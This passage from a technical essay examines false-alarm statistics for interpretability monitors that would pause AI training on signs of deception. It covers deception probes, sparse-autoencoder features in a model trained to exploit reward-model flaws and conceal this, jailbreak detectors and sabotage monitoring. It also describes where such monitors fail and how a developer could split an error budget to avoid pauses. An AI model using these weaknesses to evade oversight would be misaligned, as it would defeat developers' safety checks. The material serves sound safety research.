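An e-process has the same problem, because repeated flags count as new evidence. Suppose the developer runs the same 200 prompts at every checkpoint. About 5 percent of clean models would get at least five flags, which multiplies the evidence by 4.5 or more. If the next three checkpoints give identical results, the evidence passes 400, above the alarm level of 100. The false-alarm rate is then at least 5 percent instead of the intended 1 percent. The developer can prevent this by drawing new prompts at each checkpoint.

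Fresh prompts don't prevent false alarms whose causes persist. If the model has started to write more fiction, or the probe's scores have drifted upwards, the signal will appear at every later checkpoint. A signal that persists on fresh prompts isn't due to an unlucky choice of transcripts, but it could still be due to a harmless change in the model rather than deception. Waiting for the signal to persist also delays the pause by at least one checkpoint and misses a problem that appears only briefly.

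Sometimes there is no stable baseline. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tried to detect when a model's performance began to decline in long conversations. Performance also declined in the conversations meant as the baseline, starting from the first turn. For one of the measures, most versions of the detector had no threshold that kept false alarms to 5 percent.

### New signals and new training runs

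The calculations so far assume a fixed list of 50 features, but researchers may find new ones while the model trains. Since they don't know how many tests they will run, they can't divide the 5 percent false-alarm limit equally. They can instead give each new test a smaller fraction of the 5 percent, using an endless series of fractions that add up to 1. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026), a paper on certifying robots after each round of training, uses 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on. The first test would then get 2.5 percent and the fortieth about 0.003 percent. This keeps the chance of any false alarm within 5 percent however long the testing continues, but a signal has to be extremely strong to trigger an alarm in later tests.

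Online false discovery control avoids this by letting each discovery add to the error budget for later tests. In alpha-investing, the developer starts with an error budget of, say, 4.75 percent. Under the rules in *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026), a test at level a that finds nothing reduces the budget by a/(1 − a), and a discovery adds up to 5 percentage points. If the developer tests each new signal at 1 percent, four tests in a row can find nothing before the developer has to use a stricter level. A single discovery can add enough for almost five more tests at 1 percent.

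Two later methods, LORD and SAFFRON, refine this. LORD sets each test's significance level by how long ago earlier discoveries occurred, so the level is higher soon after a discovery and shrinks during a long run without one. SAFFRON uses up its error budget only on tests with large p-values, so the budget lasts longer when most signals have really changed and large p-values are rare. The usual guarantees for both methods require each p-value to be valid given the earlier results, which is doubtful when all the signals come from the same transcripts.

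These methods are suitable for deciding which new signals to investigate. They are risky for triggering an automatic pause because harmless discoveries also add to the budget, much as the fiction features loosened the Benjamini-Hochberg limits. deVadoss notes that alpha-investing does not control the chance of at least one false alarm.

The monitoring software changes too. In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) studied AI agents that analyse data and receive repeated updates, any of which might raise their false-alarm rate. They tested each new version on new simulated data in which there was nothing to find, and gave update r a share of the error budget proportional to 1/r². This kept the chance of ever deploying a version with too high an error rate to 0.5 percent. In two examples with a target of 5 percent, error rates reached 9.8 and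 18.3 percent without the checks and stayed below 5 percent with them. A developer could check each new probe in the same way, but would need real transcripts known to contain no misalignment, because it can't simulate an aligned language model.

If each training run has a fixed error rate, the chance of at least one error grows with the number of runs, just as it does with the number of checkpoints. For companies that repeatedly apply to have an AI system certified, deVadoss proposes that a regulator set one error budget for the whole company, which then divides it among its systems. The guarantee holds however the company divides the budget, and the company gains nothing by splitting one system into several.

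With e-processes, splitting the 5 percent budget among 20 runs delays detection only slightly. The alarm level becomes 20 times as high, which adds about 230 transcripts to the number needed to detect a rise to 3 percent. The extra transcripts are around a tenth of what the developer collects at one checkpoint.

However, letting the company divide the budget is less safe for a commitment to pause than for certification. In deVadoss's setting, the error is certifying a bad system, and a larger share of the budget makes certification easier, whereas under a commitment to pause it makes a pause more likely. A company that wanted to avoid pauses could give most of the budget to small experimental runs and almost none to its largest model, and still keep the promised company-wide error rate.

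## Experiments on systems with nothing to find

Researchers can measure how often a method raises false alarms by using it on something that can't contain what the method is meant to detect. Neuroscientists have done this with a dead fish, and interpretability researchers with language models that have random weights. Correcting for multiple comparisons removes only some of the false findings.

### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

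A functional MRI scan tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of the brain, called voxels. Researchers test whether each voxel's signal changes during a task. For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in the scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person must have been feeling. They then compared each voxel's signal during the photographs with its signal during rest, as they would have for a human volunteer.

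At a significance level of 0.001, 16 of the 8,064 voxels showed a statistically significant response to the photographs, and several of them formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. Chance alone should produce about eight. Neighbouring voxels share much of their noise, so false alarms come in clumps, as they do when several features are near-copies of each other. This makes a count of 16 less surprising. When the team controlled either the family-wise error rate or the false discovery rate, no voxels remained significant, even after they relaxed the limit from 5 to 25 percent.

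Many neuroscientists at the time used a fairly strict threshold and a minimum cluster size instead of a formal correction. In the journal article of the same name, Bennett and colleagues object that one cutoff can't suit searches of both 15,000 and 45,000 voxels. They cite simulations in which a significance threshold of 0.005 and a minimum of ten voxels nearly always produced a cluster from pure noise. A developer that paused training whenever several related features fired together would be using a similar rule of thumb.

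The original salmon scan data no longer exist, so Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, scanned another dead fish. They also found clusters before correction and none after it, although one cluster would have survived if it had been slightly larger. They recommend showing the results below the threshold and the size of each effect, because readers can more easily recognise a surviving cluster as noise when they can see that the whole image is patchy and the effects are tiny. They complain that people often cite the salmon study as proof that brain scans are unreliable. That study, whose only figure showed the uncorrected result, was meant to show that researchers should correct for multiple comparisons.

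### Networks with random weights

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, ran a similar experiment on BERT, an early language model from Google, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. They gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. At every layer, they found the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and tested whether each correlated with how positive the review was. Some correlations were significant at the 5 percent level. With 12 layers and, say, 50 components per layer, chance alone would produce about 30 such correlations. The team expected the ones they found would not survive a correction for multiple comparisons.

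A simple probe trained on the same activations also predicted the sentiment of new sentences better than chance. Correcting for multiple comparisons does little to address this result, because the result needn't come from luck. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn which activations go with "awful" and which with "superb". The activations do contain information about sentiment, but it comes from the text, not from anything the network has learned.

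Méloux and colleagues therefore compare a trained network with networks that have random weights, instead of with random guessing. They train the same probe on 100 of these random networks, then calculate a p-value by comparing the trained network with them, as a transcript is compared with its calibration set. They test this on three tasks, the last of which uses Pythia, a family of open models.

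| What the probe predicts | Compared with guessing | Compared with 100 random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a film review (BERT) | Much better at every layer | Not significantly better at any layer |
| Part of speech of a word (BERT) | Much better | Significantly better only at the middle layers |
| Latitude and longitude of a place (Pythia) | About 100 standard deviations better, even before the first layer | About 25 standard deviations better at the final layers |

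In the third task, the random networks kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in the places' coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38 percent, while the trained layers raised it slightly above 45 percent. Much of the model's apparent knowledge of where places are was therefore already in its embeddings.

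The sentiment result doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. BERT's advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and the test was fairly weak. With 100 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 0.0099, but a Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers requires 0.0042 or less, so no layer could have passed. Passing would require at least 239 random networks, or comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random one.

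Random networks take little compute to make, unlike the 19 innocent training runs the developer would need to calibrate its highest score. But they represent the wrong null hypothesis for the commitment. An honest language model has been trained on many stories and news reports about deception, so a deception probe should work better on it than on a random network. The comparison shows whether a model has learned about deception, and both honest and dishonest models learn about it.

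Testing on random networks could still help the developer choose its signals. A "deception" probe that works equally well on random networks probably responds to vocabulary, and the developer could drop it before writing the commitment. Méloux and colleagues suggest other comparisons for other questions, such as randomising only one block of the network, shuffling the labels or using a partly trained checkpoint.

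### Labels that come too easily

Sparse autoencoders can have the same problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They then used a common automated test of whether features are interpretable. In this test, a language model writes an explanation of what a feature represents, based on texts that activate it. The model then uses the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in a text activated the feature.

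In the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which a word got new random numbers each time it appeared, so the activations no longer identified the words, and the scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that a feature can get a good score just by tracking words.

Features from random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, whereas those from trained networks became more abstract in later layers. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score is not enough to show that autoencoders find anything of value in trained models. A feature with a convincing "deception" label might simply respond to the word "lie", and it would then also flag an honest conversation about lying. The developer could catch the simplest cases by checking how many different tokens activate the feature.

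A probe can also score well by memorising. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) credits Hewitt and Liang (2019) with the argument that high accuracy doesn't show that a model represents a property, since the probe may have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang's answer was the control task, which keeps the activations but replaces the labels with arbitrary ones. For a part-of-speech probe, every word gets a random part of speech, so "dog" might always count as a verb. A probe can get these labels right only by memorising which word has which label. If it does almost as well on them as on the real labels, its accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence that the model represents parts of speech.

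A developer could design a control task for deception by giving each scenario in its training data a random label, regardless of what the model did. If a probe could predict those labels on new transcripts from the same scenarios, it might be detecting scenarios rather than deception.

### What correction leaves behind

Méloux and colleagues divide the ways an interpretability result can mislead into four categories. Multiple comparisons fall under the first, and they regard these as the easy part because standard statistics can deal with them. Even if the developer's threshold were exactly right for the calibration data and the number of readings, some of these failures could still pause the training of a harmless model.

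| Failure | What goes wrong | Could it cause a false pause after perfect correction? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on luck, such as the sample, the random starting point or the number of tests | Only at the rate the developer has accepted |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | Rarely by itself, though it causes missed detections |
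| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit the data equally well | Yes |
| Mismatch | The measurement is of something other than what the claim is about | Yes |

Misspecification is the least likely of the last three to cause false alarms. A probe that can hardly tell deceptive transcripts from honest ones catches little deception, but a threshold at the 99th percentile still flags only 1 percent of the honest transcripts, as long as they resemble the calibration data.

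Méloux and colleagues illustrate non-identifiability with a tiny system that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Removing either component alone doesn't change the output. The explanations that A produces the output, that B does, and that both do therefore fit equally well, and preferring simpler explanations doesn't help decide between A and B. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by setting A to 1 when the input is 0.

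A deception probe is ambiguous in the same way if all the lies in its training data occur in role-play, because a probe for lying and a probe for playing a dishonest character would fit that data equally well. Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on role-play and tested it on three other kinds of deception. The probe ranked a deceptive response above an honest one 87 percent of the time for one kind, 71 percent for another and only 61 percent for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

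The activations did contain the information, since probes trained on the new data scored between 87 and 95 percent. When Yoo and Skapars used labelled examples of the new data to pick 8 to 15 directions in the activations, a probe trained only on role-play came close to those scores. The role-play data alone wasn't enough to find this better probe. A trigger that relied on the original probe might fire on harmless role-play.

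A probe's performance also depends on how researchers set it up. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports that the choice of system prompt explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes, far more than the training data or the layer did. On one dataset, using a probe matched to the type of deception raised the score from 0.374, which is worse than guessing, to 0.697.

A mismatch between a feature's activity and actual misalignment is the most direct cause of a false pause. For example, Anthropic had to discard flags because the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction. Correcting for multiple comparisons can't remove these flags because the feature really was unusually active.

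So Méloux and colleagues are right that multiplicity is the easier problem, at least for false alarms. It is harder to handle without hurting detection, since the strictest threshold in the developer's example would miss 94 percent of deceptive transcripts.

### A threshold set on the wrong data

Non-identifiability and mismatch are most likely to cause trouble when the model starts producing a different kind of text. Suppose a feature flags 1 percent of ordinary chats and 20 percent of harmless stories, and the developer calibrated it only on chats. If a tenth of the 2,000 transcripts at the next checkpoint are stories, the expected number of flags is 58 instead of 20. The chance of 58 or more flags under the null hypothesis is less than one in 100 billion, so the result would remain significant even after a Bonferroni correction for all 4 million readings. The null hypothesis is false because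 the scores no longer follow the calibration distribution, but they changed only because the model wrote harmless stories.

If the developer knew both rates, it would expect 58 flags and see nothing unusual. But the stories would still make deception harder to detect, because they raise the standard deviation of the count from 4.5 to 7.1. Twenty extra flags caused by real deception would then be 2.8 standard deviations above the expected number instead of 4.5.

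Real shifts can be this large. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5 percent of 200 harmless prompts from a curated collection, then applied it to harmless prompts from real users. One detector, which compares a prompt's activations with those of known harmless and malicious prompts, flagged between 11.6 and 27.2 percent of the real users' prompts, depending on the model. Without a shift, a threshold set on 200 prompts would usually flag between about 2 and 8 percent.

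Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts instead brought the false alarms closer to the target. At these thresholds, the detectors missed many attacks of certain types, including some that they ranked well overall. The thresholds from the curated prompts had made detection look better than it would be at the intended false-alarm rate.

Some probes transfer much better. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes a probe for agents that encode text, for instance in Base64. The probe raised no alarms on 1,489 harmless responses from four models. On one of the models, it also raised none in 46 harmless scenarios chosen to confuse it, such as explanations of how Base64 works. For two other models, thresholds had to be set on representative traffic. Zero alarms in 1,489 responses is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 0.2 percent, or 200 alarms in 100,000 responses. For the 46 harder scenarios, the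 upper limit is about 6 percent.

For their cyberattack probes, Kramár and colleagues include harmless security questions that look like attacks, and conversations that only discuss security. They also set thresholds on different kinds of data from those in the final test, so the reported errors reflect a shift in data like the one expected in use. A developer could use spy stories, history essays and discussions of AI safety as similar harmless examples for deception probes.

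### Deception probes on honest transcripts

Published results for deception probes usually start from a chosen false-alarm rate and report how much deception the probe catches.

| What the probe had to catch | False alarms | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Lies that a prompt induced, as first reported in 2025 | 1% | At least 96% |
| The same, with the threshold corrected | 1% | 73.2% |
| False claims, concealment or evasive answers by agents under pressure | 2% | 35.9% |
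| False denials of a hidden goal | 3% | 94% |

The first two rows concern an influential probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it reduced the detection rate by more than 20 percentage points, although the probe hadn't changed.

Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and confirmed from the models' written reasoning that they held the hidden belief. They scored detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged. Guessing scores 0.50. Detectors that read activations or output probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that a prompt induced, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on lies from the trained models.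 A low score could mean missed lies, false alarms or both.

The third row comes from Zhang and colleagues, who set their threshold on turns from tasks without pressure. An honest agent's activations may be different under pressure, so the false-alarm rate in the situations that matter could differ from 2 percent.

The last row is the best evidence that a probe can detect more than vocabulary. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) compared two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal. Only one had been trained to pursue that goal, so its denial was a lie and the other model's was honest. Because the denials were the same, the probe could not have told the models apart by their words. The team had trained the probe on a large and varied collection of lies, most of which could be recognised from the transcript alone. However, the 3 percent rate comes from a threshold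 set on the same kind of denial, so it doesn't show what the rate would be on other text.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also used probes to monitor agents for sabotage. After each step, they inserted a question and answer about what the agent had done, and read the activations on that exchange. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the harmless steps in the test itself, which makes the false-alarm rate 1 percent by construction. In one of the two test environments, long episodes caused false alarms until the team replaced a general question about unrequested actions with one about a hidden side task, but a developer might not know what to ask about. The team acknowledges that false alarms may be a challenge in realistic use.

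None of the rates in the table comes from fiction, where the right answer is open to dispute. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) considers a detector of statements that the model knows to be false, and points out that fictional text arguably isn't false, so it is unclear how a well-calibrated detector should score it. A developer would have to decide whether a character's lie counts as deception before measuring the false-alarm rate on stories.

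## Experiments that apply corrections to real features

A few researchers have used formal corrections to pick out autoencoder features in trained language models. Some looked for features whose activity differs between two kinds of text, and others for features whose removal changes the model's output. In both kinds of study, even when the correction works as intended, the selected features can have little to do with the behaviour of interest.

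### Decoy features

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) looked for features related to sentiment in the model Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative. The autoencoder had 32,768 features, and Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activity.

To control the false discovery rate, Enkhbayar used model-X knockoffs, a method from *Panning for Gold* (2016) that gives each feature a decoy.

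1. Generate a decoy for each of the 512 features. The decoys have the same averages and correlations as the real features, but the researcher creates them without using the labels.
2. Fit a single classifier that predicts sentiment from all 1,024 real and decoy features. Enkhbayar's classifier had a penalty that pushes many of the weights to zero.
3. For each feature, take the size of its weight and subtract the size of its decoy's weight. Call the difference W.
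4. Find the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.10

and keep every feature with W ≥ t.

If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, it is interchangeable with its decoy, so its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W far below zero therefore estimates how many uninformative features have W equally far above zero (*One-at-a-time knockoffs*, 2025). The method doesn't require p-values, and it works with correlated features as long as the decoys reproduce the correlations.

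Enkhbayar's threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed. For the rule to stop at that threshold, 11 features must have had a W of −0.158 or lower. The estimated share of false discoveries is then 12/129, or 9.3 percent, and one more feature with a W that low would have pushed it over the limit.

### What the 10 percent covers

The guarantee requires the decoys to follow the same joint distribution as the real features. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, which is a poor match for autoencoder features. Two of the ten highest-ranked features were active on only 5 and 7 percent of the sentences. Such a feature is exactly zero most of the time and can't be negative, whereas its decoy is almost never zero and is often negative. The classifier may then treat the two differently even if the feature adds nothing. Enkhbayar's statement that the guarantee doesn't assume normality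 is true only when the researcher knows the real distribution and uses it to make the decoys.

*Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) shows that using the wrong distribution can multiply the false discovery rate by about e^ε, where ε measures how clearly the data distinguish a feature's true distribution from the assumed one. These features are often exactly zero, which has zero probability under a normal distribution, so ε is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. The actual increase may be much smaller. *Knockoffs for the mass* (2018) found the method very robust when it made decoys from a mixture of normal distributions for features with heavier tails. But those features were continuous, so the mismatch was milder than a large spike at zero. One simple check would be to shuffle the sentiment labels many times and see how often the method still selects something.

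Choosing the 512 most active features did not inflate the error rate, because the choice didn't use the labels. But it excluded 98 percent of the features, and the rarest were the most likely to be excluded. A feature active on 1 percent of sentences has to be 50 times as strong when active as one active on half of them to reach the same average. Deception is presumably rare in ordinary text, so a developer who filtered features this way could easily discard the features they needed. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the filter may miss rare but important features.

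Enkhbayar also says that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". The false discovery rate is an average over many repetitions of a study, so the share of false positives in any one list can be higher. *Simultaneous high-probability bounds on the false discovery proportion* (2018) provides limits for a single list, including one selected with knockoffs. At 95 percent confidence, the limit is about 4.5 times the estimated number of false discoveries, so up to 53 of the 129, or 41 percent, could be false even if the decoys are perfect.

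Enkhbayar also concludes that the 75 percent of features that failed the test are noise or spurious correlations. But an informative feature can also fail, because when several features carry the same information, the classifier may divide the weight among them or give it all to one. The average W was 5.4 times as large among the selected features as among the rest, but this isn't strong evidence for the conclusion either, since the threshold separates high values of W from low ones. Splitting off the top quarter of pure normal noise in the same way would give a ratio of about 2.

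Even if all 129 associations are real, they may reflect film reviews more than what Pythia has learned. When researchers randomised BERT's weights, a probe could still predict sentiment from the model's activations.

### Removing features one at a time

Khera tested whether a model needs a feature to do its task by ablating the feature, which means removing its contribution from the activations while the model runs. The model was GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and the task was indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Khera compared the model with and without each feature and turned each set of paired results into an e-process.

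To combine the results, Khera used a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for e-values, which Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, introduced. With K features and a target rate of α, the researcher sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least

K / (k × α)

and keeps the top k features. Khera had 89 candidates and a 5 percent target. A feature on its own would have needed an e-value of 1,780, two would have needed 890 each, and six would have needed 297 each. The procedure kept six.

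To prove this, suppose the procedure keeps R features, one of which is a false discovery with e-value e. That feature adds 1/R to the share of false discoveries. The procedure kept it, so e is at least K/(R × α), which means that 1/R is at most α × e/K. The average of e is at most one when the null hypothesis is true, so each true null hypothesis adds at most α/K to the average share of false discoveries. There are at most K true null hypotheses, so that average share is at most α.

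This argument holds regardless of how the features are related, whereas the ordinary procedure needs independence, a type of positive dependence or a correction that makes it more conservative. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) adds that the guarantee holds no matter when testing stops. It also holds for any chosen group of k features if each has an e-value above K/(k × α).

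This last property helps with the earlier example of 40 fiction features and one labelled "concealing information from developers". The concealment feature needs an e-value of only about 24 if the developer reports it in a list of 41 out of 50, but 1,000 if the developer reports it alone. Unlike the ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the rule requires stronger evidence when the developer singles out a feature because of its label.

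Khera first tried the method on an artificial task with known answers, where it made no false discoveries in ten runs. On GPT-2 small, five of the six features it found already had published interpretations that fit the task. Knockoffs with normally distributed decoys found no features in the same data.

### Why the decoys found nothing

The two methods test different null hypotheses, so a feature could easily pass one test and fail the other. Knockoffs test whether a feature's activity helps predict an outcome once the other features are known, while ablation tests whether removing the feature changes the output.

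The knockoff threshold may also have made success impossible. Even if no feature has a strongly negative W, the rule requires 1/R to be at most 0.05, where R is the number of features selected, so it selects either at least 20 features or none. *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration* (2022) calls this the threshold phenomenon and notes that it applies even when several features would pass a Bonferroni test. If only six of Khera's 89 candidates mattered, knockoffs would almost always have selected none of them, however strong their effects.

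Overlapping features can also weaken knockoffs. With Enkhbayar's way of making decoys, a single pair of near-identical features makes every decoy almost a copy of its original. *Panning for Gold* notes that with exact copies, every W is zero and the method can't find anything. So although Khera's comparison shows that two methods with the same nominal error rate can return six features or none, it doesn't show that the six features were false or that knockoffs are generally too weak.

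Ablation can miss a feature's role, because another feature may carry the same information. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) studied features that respond to one particular token. Removing them lowered the model's score for that token in all eight conditions, after a single Benjamini-Hochberg correction over 208 tests. But in one family of autoencoders for Llama models, the token tended to stay near its original rank, which suggests that other features could compensate. A developer that ablated one of several overlapping deception features might wrongly conclude that it was irrelevant.

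### A model trained to conceal

Hoffend studied a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. The data were 3,573 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt, but one concealed this aim and the other confessed it. Hoffend ran each response through the model, averaged the activations at layer 50, and compared the two groups on every autoencoder feature. Forty-three features differed significantly after a Bonferroni correction.

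Hoffend's threshold of 7.6 in 10 million is 0.05 divided by the autoencoder's 65,536 features, so the correction covered every feature at that layer. But one of the five features that Hoffend lists as passing has a p-value of 4.5 in a million, about six times the threshold.

Hoffend also found oddly few p-values below 0.001. There were only 54, including the 43, while chance alone should produce about 66 across 65,536 working tests. Most features were probably inactive on all the averaged responses, so there were far fewer real tests and the correction was stricter than necessary. Hoffend also treated the paired responses as unrelated, which usually makes p-values too large. Neither problem suggests that the 43 features are flukes.

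The result replicated in a separate release of the data, but only when Hoffend measured the response by itself. Including the rest of the conversation made the difference disappear. That is plausible, since both responses in a pair follow the same prompt, so averaging in the shared text dilutes the difference between them. But measuring only the response was an extra choice that the correction didn't cover. Counting both versions of the analysis would halve the threshold, and one more of the five listed features would narrowly fail.

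It is harder to know what the features detect. The model was reading prepared responses, not writing its own, and the concealing responses used different words from the confessions. One feature often responded to stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another to opening praise such as "That's an excellent question". Hoffend ran the same responses through the original Llama model to separate the effects of training and wording. Hoffend's follow-up, *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, added two intermediate stages of training. The table shows how much more active each feature was on concealing responses than on confessions.

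| Feature | Original model | After reading about the flaws | After learning to exploit them | After learning to resist questioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33404 | 0.000 | 0.049 | 0.005 | 0.017 |
| 53054 (opening praise) | 0.020 | 0.000 | −0.005 | 0.040 |
| 6725 (stock phrases) | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| 57634 | 0.028 | −0.017 | −0.037 | 0.017 |

The original model had never learned to hide this aim, so any difference in the first column comes from the text. For the praise feature, that difference is half as large as in the final model. Feature 57634, which did not pass the correction, separated the responses better before the deceptive training than after. Hoffend concludes that the praise and stock-phrase features emerge only in the last stage. That fits the stock-phrase feature, but the praise feature already distinguished the responses in the original model.

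Feature 33404 is the best candidate for something the deceptive training created, but a developer would have had trouble using it. The difference peaked after the first stage, then fell to less than a tenth of its peak as the model learned to exploit the flaws. A threshold set at the first stage might not have flagged the finished model, which was better at concealment.

### The wrong kind of key

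*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) shows how misleading a corrected result can be when wording is the real cause. Moghadasi and Ghaderi gave GPT-2 small 300 prompts from the same indirect-object task that Khera used, and the model got 79.7 percent right. They then tested 24,576 features for differences between its successes and failures, and 146 remained significant after Holm's correction.

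The strongest feature was about 56 times as active on failures as on successes, and its published label was "cryptographic keys". Forty-five of the prompts mentioned someone handing over "the keys". GPT-2 failed on 93.3 percent of those and 7.5 percent of the others. Moghadasi and Ghaderi first suspected that the word "keys" was activating a cryptography concept that interfered with the task.

Their follow-up tests didn't support this. Removing the feature should have helped the model, but the number of correct answers on the 45 prompts fell from three to two. When they generated new prompts from five random seeds, the model kept failing on "the keys", but this feature ranked first for only one seed. Without the "keys" prompts, five features passed Holm's method instead of 146. The correction worked as intended, since the association was certainly not luck, but most of the 146 features were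 probably reacting to one word.

Sparse autoencoders may be especially prone to this. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified case in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* and find that the sparsity penalty can favour simple, stable cues over the more varied activity that goes with a behaviour. If deceptive answers tend to share a phrase, the autoencoder may learn a separate feature for the phrase while deception remains spread across many features.

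### Association and intervention

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a more general limit. Data from ordinary prompts show how a model's output depends on its activations only in the directions in which the activations vary across those prompts. Two models could behave identically on every such prompt and still respond differently when someone pushes the activations in a new direction. No score that uses only the observed activations and outputs can distinguish these models, so in general it can't determine the size, or even the sign, of an intervention's effect. Correcting the score for multiple comparisons doesn't add the missing information.

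Suppose that in the earlier system, where A and B always have the same value, the output depends only on B. A probe that reads A still predicts the output perfectly. It implies that raising A by 1 will raise the output by 1, but if A is raised and B is left alone, the output does not change.

Guo and colleagues checked how much this matters on four models and eleven tasks, using features that had passed a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. They used the models' gradients to calculate the effect of edits along those features' directions, which was typically only 3 to 5 percent of the effect implied by a probe. A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation, and computing it takes one backward pass per prompt.

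They also ablated features one at a time. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction correctly in 91 to 97 percent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 percent for the probe. The probe scored below chance partly because it used only the last token. Many features were active only on earlier tokens, so the probe predicted no change for them, which counted as wrong. The gradient became unreliable for most features when the edit was five times the feature's highest observed activation.

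The usual scores can also misrank features. In an example that Guo and colleagues chose afterwards, a Gemma model completed the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that ranked first hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", but removing the one that ranked 23rd raised it from 34.9 to 40.3 percent. Guo and colleagues still consider the scores useful for finding candidates, which researchers can then test by intervening.

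### Error bars for interventions

An intervention gives a noisy result, and researchers can keep running it until the result looks good. Asiaee addresses this with intervals that remain valid however often someone checks them. For each possible value m of the true average effect, the evidence against m starts at 1, and each new result y multiplies it by

1 + λ × (y − m)

where λ is a bet chosen before seeing y. By Ville's inequality, the evidence against the true average has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. The 95 percent interval contains every value of m whose evidence is still below 20.

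Asiaee tested this on GPT-2 small, again with the indirect-object task, by running the model on a corrupted prompt and copying in the activations of 13 attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between tokens, from a run on the intact prompt. This restored about 97 percent of the original behaviour. Establishing that the true figure was at least 90 percent took 102 runs, compared with 1,875 for a standard method that assumes the results vary as much as possible. Across the experiments, the new method needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs.

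The saving comes from adjusting to how much the results vary, not from adaptive sampling, which Asiaee's framework also permits. With adaptive sampling, a researcher can concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail and weight the results to correct for that choice. In one experiment on a small image classifier, this increased the number of runs needed from 64 to 131. Adaptive sampling was more useful for finding failures than for confirming that an explanation was accurate.

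The choice of interventions can matter more than the statistics. Asiaee compared the image classifier with a simplified version while swapping internal values between images. The two agreed 99 percent of the time when about a tenth of the values were swapped, but only 69 percent when half were. An interval applies to one choice of interventions, and Asiaee says it can't show whether the measurement captures the right causal structure.

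Testing many components requires a correction here too. Asiaee recommends Bonferroni for now and proposes replacing it with the e-value procedure that Khera used.

### Using a corrected list

A feature could reliably indicate deception without causing it, so the results from Guo and colleagues are no objection to a trigger that uses associations. They do show that a corrected list alone can't establish that a feature makes the model deceive or that removing it would make the model honest.

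But the association also has to hold in new situations and be strong enough to use. With 3,573 confessions and 3,573 concealing responses, a feature can pass Hoffend's correction if its average scores on the two groups differ by only about 0.12 standard deviations. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that flagged 1 percent of confessions would flag only 1.4 percent of concealing responses. Even the feature with the smallest p-value on Hoffend's list would flag only about 2 percent.

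Combining features can help. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's data, the top feature ranked a failure above a success 84 percent of the time, and the top 100 together did so 93 percent. A simple probe on the raw activations did just as well as the 100 features, and it suits a trigger better because it is one signal instead of 100. On those prompts, however, the probe was probably also detecting the word "keys".

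A corrected list like Hoffend's supports only the claim that these features respond differently to two sets of texts in this model, by more than chance would explain. That is enough to choose candidate features for a trigger. Before using them, the developer would need to measure their false-alarm rates on new, honest responses, including ones that open with praise or begin "As an AI language model".

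## What developers' monitoring systems do with many signals

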